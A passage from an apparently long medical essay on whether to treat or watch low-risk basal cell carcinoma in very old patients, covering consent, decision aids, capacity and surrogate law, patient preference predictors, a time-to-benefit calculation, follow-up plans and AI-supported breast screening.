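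The options should include leaving the lesion alone. B needs to know what each one involves and when he would feel the benefits and the harms. In Crüts and colleagues' study, 46% of patients remembered being offered only one treatment. One of DuMontier and colleagues' ethicists thought that patients should choose only among options their doctors consider medically appropriate, but the panel agreed that doctors must respect a refusal. So the dermatologist does not have to offer B a cream that she thinks is unsafe so near his eye. She should mention leaving the lesion alone even if she advises against it, because he has the right to refuse surgery and needs to know what would happen if he did.

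She can check that B has understood by asking him to explain the choice in his own words. He might say he wants the operation before the cancer reaches his brain. Surgery may still be right for him, but he would be choosing it out of a fear she could have relieved.

They also need to agree who will decide. Doctors had chosen the treatment for most of the 13 patients whom Karponis and colleagues interviewed. Some had wanted that, but most would have liked to take part and found the options hard to compare. Catalan-Griffiths, Pasquali and colleagues studied 107 people in Spain choosing a treatment for a low-risk superficial BCC (*Shared decision-making quality and decisional regret*, 2023). Among those aged 80 or over, 56% were seriously unsure about their decision, compared with 22% of those under 60. The researchers suggested that older patients may be used to doctors deciding, or may feel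 overwhelmed by information.

B can ask the dermatologist to choose for him, provided she knows what he cares about. But she should not assume he felt involved just because she thinks he was. In the Spanish study, patients' and doctors' ratings of how far they had shared the decision were only weakly related. B usually has time to go home and think. Seeing the same dermatologist when he comes back would help, and van Egmond, Lugtenberg and colleagues (2020) report in *What are the most important factors in basal cell carcinoma follow-up care* that people with a BCC want this too.

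### A decision aid for people who may not live long

A patient decision aid sets out the options for a particular medical choice and helps patients compare them. Junn and colleagues developed one for people with a low-risk BCC and a limited life expectancy. They interviewed people aged 85 or over, and people in their late seventies and early eighties whose other illnesses gave them an estimated life expectancy of under five years. The aid went through 18 versions, and 24 patients, 13 geriatricians and 21 dermatologists commented on it.

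The final version is a paper handout that a 13-year-old should be able to read. It describes BCC as a cancer that does not usually spread or affect how long a person lives. A table compares Mohs surgery, ordinary surgery, scraping, creams and watchful waiting. Short stories describe imaginary patients who chose different options for different reasons. The stories replaced a survey in which patients ranked statements such as "I want to avoid surgery", because patients could not tell which treatment matched their answers.

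Life expectancy was harder to handle. In an early draft, the team explained that waiting suits people who may die before their cancer spreads, but geriatricians warned that patients react badly to hearing this. The team also included a ten-question score that estimates survival, but removed it because patients misread it. Doctors said they would prefer to use the score themselves.

Removing it was probably sensible, but the handout now only implies the main reason for its readers to consider waiting. A patient could learn from it that a BCC grows slowly without realising that she may die before hers causes trouble. Her doctor has to raise this, perhaps by explaining that the benefits of treatment would mostly come in several years' time and asking whether she would like to talk about how she is likely to be by then.

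Junn and colleagues also had no good figures on how untreated BCCs progress, because they published a year before the Dutch study of watchful waiting. An updated handout could include that study's results.

In the published testing, people thought aloud in interviews as they read the handout. These interviews can show whether patients understand the handout, but not whether it helps them make better decisions, which the team planned to test next. All the participants came from one place, and the patients were mostly white.

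The American Society for Dermatologic Surgery has a shorter aid for people over 80, *How should I treat LOW RISK BASAL CELL SKIN CANCER* (2020), which covers tumours on the head and neck. It lists six options, including watching the cancer, and gives cure rates of 0% for watching and 97% to 99% for Mohs surgery. Both figures are fair, but comparing them makes waiting look like a treatment that always fails. It would help patients more to know the chance that an untreated tumour will cause trouble in their lifetime, but nobody knows it. The aid also warns that some of its options may not suit tumours on the eyelid, nose or ear. *The development and validation of a decision aid* (Banks, Odili and colleagues, 2022) describes an aid that might help B more, because it is for patients with a high-risk BCC who are choosing between surgery and radiotherapy.

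Researchers in the Netherlands have tested another aid for superficial BCC in clinics. Van Delft, Essers and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for patients with superficial basal cell carcinoma*, compared 103 patients from before the clinics introduced it with 109 from afterwards. Average uncertainty about the decision hardly changed (22.8 and 22.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). The share of correct answers in a knowledge test rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. Van Delft, Moermans and colleagues (2025), in *Surgery or Non-invasive Treatment for Superficial Basal Cell Carcinoma*, reported that in the same groups, 48.6% of patients with the aid and 40.8% without it preferred a non-surgical treatment, a difference that could be due to chance.

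These patients were fairly sure of their decisions even without the aid, so it couldn't reduce their uncertainty much. But the effect was also small in *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, which combined eight studies and found that uncertainty fell by about 3 points out of 100. A handout is cheap and B could take it home, but it can't replace the conversation.

### Why older people accept or refuse waiting

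For *Barriers and facilitators to mobile health and active surveillance use* (2021), Johnson, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 33 people, mostly older dermatology patients with a few caregivers, about how they would feel if a doctor suggested watching a low-risk skin cancer.

Those in favour of waiting often felt they had already had enough biopsies or hospital stays. Others trusted their doctor's judgement, and one was happy to wait "as long as I know somebody's watching". Age was the only theme that always counted in favour of waiting. A 92-year-old would not worry about such a cancer now but would probably have had it treated in their early eighties. That happens to match the difference between A and B.

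Some of the participants who opposed watchful waiting had good reasons. One man who had already had a BCC scraped off compared the cost to a hamburger's and could not see why he should keep going back to have one watched. Another participant did not want the burden of judging changes and thought a professional should do it. People who worry a lot about their health expected waiting to add to their worries. A leaflet will not change these views, and doctors have no reason to try to change them.

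Other objections rested on beliefs that a doctor could correct. One participant wanted a BCC removed because it might grow and disfigure them, but would consider waiting if it grew so slowly that they would probably die first. Another was wary because their father had had melanoma. A doctor could ask whether anyone in the family has had skin cancer and explain how a BCC differs.

The participants also discussed sending photographs to the clinic from home. Several said they could not photograph their own backs, and one felt sorry for people in their eighties and nineties who have nobody to help. A's care staff could take the photographs for her, but someone living alone might need a visit from a nurse.

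The study is better at showing what kinds of reasons people have than how common those reasons are. Most participants were well educated, nearly all were white, and only three were 80 or over. They were also answering a hypothetical question, and people may feel differently about a real cancer. The researchers excluded anyone with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, so nobody like A took part.

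### Consent to the AI and consent to treatment

Agreeing to an assessment by AI is a separate decision from agreeing to treatment, and patients need information about each. B might be happy for software to assess his photographs and still refuse surgery. Another patient might insist on seeing a dermatologist and then accept whatever treatment she recommends.

In its *Committee discussion*, NICE says that to accept or decline the AI, patients need to know enough about waiting times and how well the AI performs compared with a dermatologist, whether the dermatologist examines them in person or looks at photographs. They should also know whether a clinician will check the result, what will happen to their photographs, and what happens if they decline, including any longer wait.

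Patients may have reservations even where acceptance is high, as at two hospital sites where 86% agreed to autonomous use. NICE cites research in which people generally supported DERM but many also wanted to see a dermatologist in person. The lay members of its committee worried that patients cleared by the AI alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP.

Consent to treatment requires much more. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a doctor must discuss the reasonable alternatives and explain any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think important, or that the doctor should realise matters to this particular patient. B's dermatologist should tell him about scarring, bleeding, possible damage to the eyelid or tear duct, and the chance that the tumour will return. If he relies on driving or reading, even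 a short period with a swollen eye could matter to him. A biopsy also needs his consent, and he should know beforehand what the result might change.

An older patient should also know before the AI assessment that it could find a cancer that would never have harmed them. Any test for skin cancer can do this, but the warning is easy to leave out when the test is only a photograph.

### Whether the patient can make this decision

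Decision-making capacity is specific to a particular decision at a particular time. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to assume that adults have capacity unless there is evidence that they don't. A patient lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. To have capacity under California's similar law, patients need to understand the significant benefits, risks and alternatives, and be able to make and communicate a decision.

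Suppose a woman with moderate dementia has a BCC on her arm. Her doctor should talk to her at a time of day when she is usually alert, check that her hearing aid works and invite someone she knows. He could explain that the lump is a slow-growing cancer, that he can cut it out after an injection, and that it may be safe to leave but might bleed one day. He then asks her what the lump is and what would happen if he removed it or left it. If she replies that it doesn't hurt and she would rather not have a needle, she probably has capacity for this decision, even if she can no longer manage her money and forgets the conversation by evening.

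A patient who has dementia, scores low on a memory test or makes a choice the doctor thinks unwise may still be able to make the decision. If B understands that he could lose tissue around his eye and still refuses surgery because he dreads hospitals, he is entitled to refuse. If he is confused after pneumonia, the doctor should wait until he recovers.

A's dementia is advanced, so she probably can't understand even a simple explanation. The doctor should still try to explain and should record what happened. Her reactions matter even if she can't decide, particularly if she becomes frightened when someone touches her back.

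### Who decides when the patient cannot

The two main standards for deciding on someone else's behalf are substituted judgement, which calls for the decision the patient would have made, and best interests, which calls for the decision that is best for her. They can conflict. For example, a patient might always have wanted every suspicious lump removed, but an operation now could terrify her and bring no benefit.

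England bases the decision on the patient's best interests, which the Act defines broadly. Whoever decides must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and the views of people who care for her. They must not assume what is best from her age or condition alone. California puts her known instructions and wishes first. If those don't provide an answer, the decision is based on her best interests, including her personal values.

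| | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions made in advance | A valid refusal of a particular treatment is binding if it covers the situation. Other statements of wishes are not binding, but count. | Doctors must generally follow instructions in an advance directive, with some exceptions. |
| Someone the patient appointed | An attorney with a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare | An agent with a power of attorney for health care |
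| Nobody appointed | The clinician usually decides, after consulting family and carers where practicable. | A clinician or hospital may choose a suitable relative or close friend to decide. |

Families in England are often surprised that being next of kin does not give them the power to consent to or refuse treatment on a patient's behalf. A power of attorney for money doesn't give them that power either. If doctors propose serious medical treatment for a patient who has no family or friends they can appropriately consult, the NHS must normally involve an independent advocate.

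### Deciding for A

Suppose A lives in England and has a daughter who visits every week. A's doctor should first ask whether A made an advance decision or appointed an attorney for health and welfare. If she did neither, the doctor has to decide in A's best interests, and he needs the daughter's help.

He should ask the daughter what A would have thought, because she may otherwise say what she herself would want. He should also ask whether A went to the doctor with every spot or avoided doctors, and whether anyone in the family had had skin cancer. Care staff can add whether A scratches at the lesion and how she reacts when they wash or dress her.

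Suppose the daughter says her mother hated fuss, and staff say A hits out when anyone changes a dressing. Leaving a symptomless lesion alone then looks best under both standards, provided the dermatologist is fairly confident it is a slow-growing BCC. The doctor should record who took part, what they said and why he made the decision.

The decision would be harder if the daughter said that A had always wanted cancer removed at once. The doctor should take that seriously as evidence of A's values. But A may have been thinking of dangerous cancers, at a time when she could understand an operation and look forward to the result. The doctor could ask the daughter whether A ever discussed what she would want if she became very ill or confused. English law would allow staff to hold A down to remove the lesion only if restraint was necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to that harm.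 That would be difficult to show for a painless lump on her back.

Treatment might still be in her interests later if the lesion began to trouble her, even if she once disliked hospitals. If the daughter and the doctor can't agree about something serious, they can ask for a second opinion and, if necessary, go to the Court of Protection.

In California, the clinic could choose the daughter to make the decision. A decision aid written for relatives might help her. *Supporting breast cancer screening decisions for caregivers of older women with dementia* describes a trial of such an aid, although it concerns mammograms. A version for slow-growing skin cancers could explain that choosing not to treat is not neglect.

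### Software that predicts the patient's choice

The case for using software in substituted judgement begins with how badly relatives do at it. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). Patients in these studies said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and relatives or other chosen people tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the person predicting or had already discussed the matter with them.

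Written instructions don't reliably solve the problem. In a randomised trial, *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Peter Ditto and colleagues found that relatives predicted a patient's wishes no better after reading the patient's advance directive, even when they had discussed it with the patient. Deciding can also hurt the relatives. A review by Wendler and Annette Rid (2011) found that at least a third of people who make treatment decisions for others suffer emotional effects such as guilt or doubt, sometimes for years.

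Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations if they lost capacity, and record characteristics such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely it is that an incapacitated patient would have wanted a treatment.

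An invented example shows how this could help A. Suppose that 80 out of 100 women like her would want doctors to leave a painless BCC alone if they had advanced dementia, 20 would want it removed, and their daughters are right 68% of the time, whichever choice their mothers would want. About 40 daughters would say "remove it", and about 26 of them would be wrong. If A's daughter says "remove it", she is more likely to be wrong than right. But her answer should count for much more if she remembers A talking about exactly this situation.

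Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would train a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. This might reveal that A hated fuss, which a survey would not show. But a 92-year-old may have left little digital text, and her messages to friends may reveal little about her views on skin surgery.

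Some object that using statistics about other people fails to treat A as an individual. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compares this to a court deciding a case on statistics alone, which most people think unfair even when the statistics make the verdict likely to be correct. Defenders reply that relatives also rely on general assumptions, and that an accurate prediction would make A more likely to receive the care she wanted. I find this reply fairly convincing when nobody knows what the patient thought, but weak when a relative can report something she said. The personalised version partly avoids the objection, but it requires searching through private messages that A may never have wanted anyone to read.

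Some patients would also rather have their family decide, even if the family gets it wrong. They could say so in advance, and a doctor could treat the prediction as advice to the family. But a daughter who sees "80% likely to refuse" may feel unable to disagree, so the doctor could ask for her view before showing her the prediction.

It is also hard to know whether a predictor works. Researchers can test it on people who still have capacity, but they can't ask A what she would have chosen. Healthy people imagining dementia may misjudge what it is like, and a model trained on A's old letters would predict what she would have chosen when she wrote them. Philosophers disagree about how much her earlier views should bind her care now. Relatives face the same difficulty, but they can at least see whether she is frightened or in pain.

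Most of this research concerns life support, and a predictor for small skin cancers would need its own survey. Asking some patients in advance would be simpler. People who have had one BCC often get another, so a dermatologist treating a patient with early dementia could ask what the patient would want done about the next one if they can no longer decide, and write down the answer.

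## Choosing treatment or watchful waiting, and following up

A doctor can take four steps to decide whether to treat a BCC or leave it alone. She confirms that the lesion can safely wait, compares how long it would take to cause trouble with how long the patient is likely to live, weighs the burden of each option for this patient, and then applies the patient's priorities. These steps favour leaving A's lesion alone and operating on B, and neither conclusion depends on exact numbers.

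### Whether the lesion can wait

Doctors should not delay when a lesion might be an SCC, a melanoma or a Merkel cell carcinoma, unless the patient is so close to death that nobody would treat it. A BCC that already hurts or bleeds is usually worth treating too, because the patient benefits as soon as the wound heals. Symptoms are common. According to Physician's Weekly, almost 61% of the tumours in the Dutch study of watchful waiting caused none at first, so about four in ten did.

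For other BCCs, the type and the site matter most. In *Basal Cell Skin Cancer* (2021), an interview about the Dutch study, van Winden recommended discussing watchful waiting especially for small nodular or superficial BCCs away from the face. She told Radboudumc that a millimetre of growth can matter a lot near the eye but makes little difference on the back. Van Coile and colleagues add that infiltrative BCCs are harder to monitor than superficial ones. They urge caution with tumours on the head and neck, but think doctors can still postpone treatment there to suit the patient's health or wishes, because most of these tumours grow slowly.

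A's lesion can wait if a dermatologist agrees that it looks like a slow-growing BCC. B's can wait a few weeks while he finds someone to look after his wife, but waiting indefinitely would be a poor choice.

### A formula for time to benefit

The Dutch researchers give a simple example, which the limbic quotes. If a patient's BCC would start to cause complaints in two years and she is likely to live for five, she probably still benefits from treatment. But a doctor knows neither of these times in advance. A might live longer than anyone expects, or her lesion might start bleeding next month. It is better to add up the chances year by year:

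Benefit of treating now = H × (S₁ × p₁ + S₂ × p₂ + S₃ × p₃ + …)

Treatment is worthwhile if this benefit is greater than C, the burden of treating now. The terms are:

- S₁ is the chance that the patient is alive in the first year, S₂ the chance that she is alive in the second, and so on. These are questions of fact, though the answers are uncertain.
- p₁ is the chance that the untreated lesion first causes trouble in the first year if she is alive, p₂ the chance that it first does so in the second, and so on. These are also questions of fact, but only after someone has decided what counts as trouble, which is a value judgement.
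- H is the harm that treatment would avoid, such as weeks of bleeding followed by an operation. Doctors can describe the harm, but how bad it would be for this patient is a value judgement.
- C includes the journey, the injection, the wound and the risk of complications. How much these matter to the patient is again a value judgement.

Only the ratio between H and C matters, so nobody has to measure them separately. The doctor could ask B to imagine ten men like him who all have the operation now, and then ask how many of them would have to avoid a larger operation later to make operating on all ten worthwhile. If B says three or four, he thinks the larger operation is about three times as bad as the one he could have now.

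### The assumptions for A and B

| | A | B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 60% chance of surviving each year | 92% in the first year, then one percentage point lower each year | Life tables, adjusted for frailty |
| Chance of trouble | 10% a year | 20% a year | Dutch study, adjusted for site |
| Harm avoided (H) | Twice the burden of treatment | Three times the burden of treatment | Value judgement |

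The survival figures start from the Office for National Statistics' *Life expectancy in care homes, England and Wales* (2023) and an earlier edition. In 2011 and 2012, women aged 95 or over in care homes could expect to live another 2.7 years on average. A is slightly younger, but she is probably much frailer than the average resident. A 60% chance of surviving each year gives her a 36% chance of living two years, close to the 37% for people with similarly low Karnofsky scores. Her average survival would be about two years.

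Men aged 90 or over outside care homes could expect to live another 5.5 years in 2021 and 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. B is 84 and manages well, so seven years is a reasonable estimate for him, and the yearly chances in the table produce roughly that average. They give him a 67% chance of living another four years. This is slightly lower than the Lee index suggests, so the calculation favours waiting a little more than it would using the index.

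For A, trouble means a new symptom such as bleeding or itching. About 8% of the Dutch tumours caused such a symptom over a median of nine months, or roughly 10% a year.

B's tumour could grow towards the eye and need a larger operation before he feels anything. In the Dutch study, 21.4% of the low-risk tumours grew by more than 2 mm, which would be about 27% over a full year at the same rate. Some of that growth was probably measurement error, and a tumour can also grow away from the eye, so the figure in the table is 20%. If a biopsy showed an infiltrative BCC, the figure should be much higher, since 55% of the high-risk tumours grew by more than 2 mm.

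The harm ratios are guesses at what the patients would think. If A's lesion started to bleed, she would have to put up with the bleeding and then the same scraping she could have had earlier, so the harm is about twice the burden of treating it now. For B, the harm is an operation that might involve rebuilding part of the eyelid or the tear duct. The burden of operating now includes a swollen eye and a small risk of complications, which occurred in 4.6% of patients over 80 in the study that AJMC describes.

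### The results

For each year, the table multiplies each patient's chance of being alive halfway through the year by the chance that the lesion first causes trouble that year.

| Year | A alive | A's first trouble | A: both | B alive | B's first trouble | B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 96% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 88% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 29% | 8.1% | 2.3% | 80% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
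| 4 | 17% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 71% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 63% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| 6 to 10 | | | 0.8% | | | 9.8% |
| Total | | | 17% | | | 66% |

The chance of a first trouble falls each year because some lesions have already caused trouble by then.

A has about a 17% chance that the lesion will bother her before she dies. The benefit of treating her now is 0.17 × 2, or about 0.35 times the burden of treatment, so treatment would burden her almost three times as much as it would help her. For B, the benefit is 0.66 × 3, or about twice the burden. Treatment sometimes fails, so the true benefits are a little smaller, but B's would still exceed the burden.

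Changing one assumption at a time shows how wrong the numbers would have to be:

| Assumption | A should have treatment if it is | B should wait if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of trouble | above 40% | below about 7% |
| Average survival | above about nine years | below about two years |

Watchful waiting would still be the better choice for A if her lesion were infiltrative and had a 30% chance of causing trouble each year, because the benefit of treatment would be only 0.83 times the burden. This is a good reason not to take a biopsy just to find out which type of BCC she has. However, two moderate changes together could reverse the answer. A woman of 92 who was likely to live another four or five years and had that infiltrative tumour would be better off with treatment.

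B's answer could change if his health seriously declined. If he had a major stroke and his life expectancy fell below two years, an operation that is sensible today might not be worth it.

The least reliable numbers are the chances of trouble, because they come from a short study of patients who had chosen to wait. In the same *Basal Cell Skin Cancer* interview, van Winden said that researchers still need to find out how long BCCs take to cause symptoms. The risk may well increase as a tumour grows. If A's risk were 10% in the first year and rose by ten percentage points every year, her total chance of trouble would be 29%, and waiting would still be better. For B, a rising risk would strengthen the case for surgery.

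### A smaller procedure, a cream or treatment for comfort

A gentler treatment, with a lower burden, is another option besides the best operation and doing nothing. For A, it would be worth doing now only if it were at most about a third as burdensome as scraping.

Freezing the lesion with liquid nitrogen might come close, since it is quick and needs little aftercare. Van Coile and colleagues describe a study of eight older patients with BCCs on the lower legs, who had no infections or recurrences over 28 months after a single session. But the wounds took a median of 63 days to heal, and A might pick at hers. The doctor should ask the care staff how A coped with her last wound before offering this treatment.

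Fluorouracil cream probably wouldn't suit her any better than imiquimod. It clears about 80% of superficial BCCs, but someone has to apply it twice a day for four weeks. For lesions that older patients can't easily reach, Van Coile and colleagues suggest treatments that a clinician gives.

If A's lesion starts to bleed, her doctor can treat it for comfort only. A soft dressing may be enough. If it isn't, he could scrape or freeze the part that bleeds without trying to remove every cancer cell, because she is unlikely to live long enough for the tumour to grow back and bother her again. The formula supports this because the chance of trouble is now 100%, and the benefit of relieving it is likely to exceed the burden unless she is within days or weeks of death.

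B could have an ordinary excision instead of Mohs surgery. Van Coile and colleagues report that an excision takes one hour on average and Mohs surgery takes three. They question whether Mohs surgery is worthwhile for older people with several serious illnesses, because such patients in their unpublished study lived a median of only 3.6 years afterwards. B has had a heart attack and has diabetes, so his surgeon should consider this. But Mohs surgery is probably still the better choice, because B will probably live longer than 3.6 years and it removes less healthy tissue, which is scarce beside the eye.

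If B became too ill for surgery, he could have a short course of radiotherapy. In one study of patients aged 70 to 90 with early skin cancers, treatment on six consecutive days made the tumour disappear in 97%, and 93.2% of the tumours were still under control two years later. Other patients had one session a week, with similar results.

B could also postpone surgery for six months. With a 20% yearly risk, the tumour has about a one in ten chance of growing enough in that time to cause trouble. He might reasonably accept that risk to look after his wife through an illness, but probably not just because a doctor thinks 84 is too old for surgery.

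### Applying the patient's priorities

The patient's priorities can change the answer even if nobody disputes the facts. B should wait if he thinks a larger operation later would be less than one and a half times as bad as an operation now, as he might if he dreads all surgery equally. But a man who would lie awake every night thinking about an untreated cancer might want surgery even for a tiny lesion on his back. The doctor should count that worry as a burden of waiting.

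Van Coile and colleagues describe a survey in which people considering surveillance of a BCC worried most often about growth (41%) and spread (38%). Their concerns fell significantly after they watched an educational video, though B would still be right to worry about growth.

A's priorities could also change the answer in her case. Suppose her daughter says that A was always ashamed of marks on her skin and still covers this one with her hand. Then the lesion already causes her distress that the calculation didn't include, and removing it may be kind.

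### How often to check, and what should prompt treatment

The Dutch researchers recommend a visit every three to six months. At each visit, the doctor should also ask whether waiting is still the right choice, according to The Hospitalist. The visits should not burden the patient more than treatment would, as the limbic reports, but they probably would burden B more, because even one every six months would mean 14 in seven years.

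Watchful waiting in the strict sense, with no routine checks, would suit A if the diagnosis were certain. Without a biopsy, some early checks are sensible because an SCC would probably become noticeable within months. Someone could photograph the lesion after six weeks and then every three months for the first year. If it hardly changes, the staff could then watch only for symptoms.

The doctor should agree in advance what will prompt a new assessment. No trial has tested particular thresholds for BCC, so these are only suggestions:

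| Change | A | B, if he postpones surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding or a sore that does not heal | A GP or nurse examines it within two weeks | A dermatologist examines it within two weeks |
| Pain or constant itching | Relieve it, with a small procedure if necessary | Offer surgery |
| Growth | More than 2 mm in three months or 4 mm in a year | Any growth that a second measurement confirms |
| Approach to the eye | Does not apply | Arrange surgery promptly |
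| Change of mind | Her daughter or the staff can ask for a new decision | He can have surgery whenever he asks |

The growth thresholds for A come from *Evaluation of Watchful Waiting and Tumor Behavior*. Only about one in ten low-risk BCCs would be expected to grow by more than 4.28 mm in a year. Growth of 2 mm in three months is equivalent to 8 mm a year, which is fast even for an infiltrative BCC. Growth beyond either threshold would be a reason to question the diagnosis.

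A trigger should prompt the doctor to reassess the patient as well as the lesion. If A's lesion has grown by 5 mm but she is now dying of pneumonia, her doctor should keep her comfortable and leave the lesion untreated. B may now want the operation even though his lesion hasn't changed, because his wife has moved into a care home and he no longer has his reason for waiting.

### Checks in a care home

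Care staff are well placed to watch the lesion on A's back because they see it whenever they wash her. They can do this without diagnosing anything, as long as they know what the lesion looked like at the start and whom to call if it bleeds, crusts over, turns into a firm lump or makes her flinch.

One senior carer or nurse should be responsible for this, and someone else should cover absences. A's care plan should include the instructions with a photograph and measurement of the lesion, because staff change often and a new carer may otherwise assume nobody has noticed it. A GP or community nurse can check the lesion during a visit for something else, perhaps every six months, and ask A's daughter whether she is still comfortable with the plan.

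Checking should stop when no result would lead anyone to act. If A were in her last weeks, staff would have no reason to measure the lesion, but they should still treat any pain or bleeding. Checks should also stop, or become simpler, if they frighten her. If B became too frail for surgery, his doctor could stop the scheduled measurements and treat the tumour only if it bothered him, but should tell him that the aim had changed.

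### Photographs and measurements from home

A photograph can save the patient a trip when the only question is whether the lesion has visibly changed, but it can't show whether the lesion is firm or painful, or whether the patient still wants to wait. One participant in *Barriers and facilitators to mobile health and active surveillance use* thought a doctor needed to see and feel the lesion, and another worried that the pictures wouldn't be clear enough. One had too little feeling in their fingers to use a phone easily. But a 92-year-old liked the idea and asked how long taking a picture would take, and another participant thought it would show "that somebody cared".

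Software could measure the lesion in each picture and plot its growth. There seems to be no published trial of this for BCCs that patients photograph at home, and small differences in how someone holds the phone could cause large errors. If a carer photographs A's 9 mm lesion from an angle of 30 degrees, it can look 7.8 mm wide in one direction. If the next carer holds the phone parallel to the skin, the lesion will seem to have grown by 1.2 mm, more than a typical low-risk BCC grows in a year. A small paper ruler beside the lesion would help, as long as it lies flat against the skin and points in the direction of the measurement. The blurred edge of many BCCs would still cause errors.

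For now, measurements from home are probably most useful for finding large changes on the back or limbs. A clinic could ask A's care home for a picture every three months and visit only if a second picture confirmed that the lesion had grown. For B, even a millimetre's change might matter, so a dermatologist should examine him in person. Software that measured growth accurately could replace some of A's checks, but someone would still have to ask about symptoms and review the decision.

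Diagnostic software such as DERM creates a different problem because it assesses each picture on its own. If a new GP photographs A's lesion next year, the software will probably flag it again. The second flag adds almost nothing to what her doctors already know, but it may restart the urgent referral and frighten her daughter.

The label could also change from BCC to something more serious just because the lighting is different. If each picture of an unchanged lesion has a 10% chance of this, taking four pictures a year gives about a 34% chance of at least one more serious label that year.

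If the AI gives a lesion a more serious label, the dermatologist should compare the new picture with the old ones and ask the staff about symptoms, because the lesion may have changed or the first diagnosis may have been wrong. If nothing has changed, she can leave the plan as it is. A's record should therefore include the original photograph, the date, the doctor's name and a short note: "Probable BCC on back, 9 mm. Best-interests decision not to treat. Review if it bleeds, hurts or grows by more than 2 mm in three months." A flag on a different lesion needs its own decision.

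If the lesion bleeds, the care staff should ring the GP instead of taking another picture, because DERM is not meant for bleeding lesions.

### How mistakes show in the record

A missing review date is the easiest mistake to spot. When a patient's notes contain only "watch and wait", a reader can't tell whether somebody has planned the next check or everyone has forgotten the lesion. The man with the tumour on his ear may have waited three years without a scheduled review. A clinic could search its records for every untreated BCC without a future review and ask the responsible doctor whether this was deliberate.

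Some patients wait because nobody has made a decision. In the Dutch study, 46% had circumstantial reasons for waiting, such as difficulty with transport, and some had not fully understood or taken in what doctors told them about BCC. These may be acceptable reasons to wait a month, but a patient who misses an appointment because she has no lift hasn't chosen watchful waiting. If the clinic then discharges her for not attending, it is making that decision for her.

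The harm can be severe. Varga, Korom and colleagues (2010), in *Neglected Basal Cell Carcinomas in the 21st Century*, describe five people who came to a Hungarian hospital with advanced BCCs between 2000 and 2009. They list fear of treatment, old age and getting used to a slowly growing tumour among the reasons people delay seeking help. Care home staff can also get used to a tumour, especially if each carer assumes that the last one reported it. The record of a deliberate decision to wait should include a name, a date and a reason. If nobody can find these, the doctor should start again from the first step.

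The opposite mistake is to book treatment before anyone has assessed the patient. A's daughter might receive a letter with a date for surgery when the hospital has seen only a photograph of her mother's back. Booking early can be efficient for someone like B, as long as he can still discuss alternatives and cancel. For A, it makes the operation the default, and her daughter may feel that questioning it means refusing cancer treatment.

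The signs are again in the record, which may describe the lesion in detail but not mention A's dementia, who speaks for her or what would happen without surgery. Before confirming an operation for a very old or frail patient, the booking clerk could check that a clinician has recorded this information. If it is missing, the clerk should ask the clinician to ring the care home before anyone arranges transport.

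## The same choice in breast, prostate and thyroid cancer

Doctors can also leave some breast, prostate and thyroid cancers untreated, at least for a time. Unlike almost all BCCs, some of these cancers kill, so wrongly deciding to wait can lead to much worse than a larger operation. Randomised trials have tested waiting in prostate cancer and in one early form of breast cancer, but not in BCC.

### What AI adds to breast screening

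MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, tested AI in routine breast screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on those with higher scores. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

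| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | 68 | 45 |
| Invasive, up to 20 mm | 226 | 168 |
| Invasive, over 20 mm | 44 | 48 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, 23 in situ and 53 invasive. Almost all the extra invasive cancers were small. Radiologists also did 44% less reading. This is a very good result for a screening programme, and the trial's design makes it much stronger evidence than the accuracy studies of DERM.

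It is harder to say how many of the 76 women benefited. If all 76 cancers had been about to appear between screenings, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11, which could be due to chance. Most of the other 65 or so were probably growing more slowly. Some would have been found at a later screening and some might never have caused trouble, but all of them are included as successes in the sensitivity figure.

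*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the small, invasive tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Some of Hernström and colleagues' findings support this. The AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, and it had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade. A woman of 55 has decades in which a tumour like that could grow and spread, while a woman of 80 may not.

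MASAI can't settle the question for very old women because only about 11% of its participants were 70 or over, and none was older than 80. Among women aged 60 and over, false alarms were more common with AI than without it. Sei Lee and colleagues estimated in *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (2013) that screening 1,000 women takes about 10.7 years to prevent one death from breast cancer. Better software might shorten that a little, but A would still have almost no chance of living long enough to benefit.

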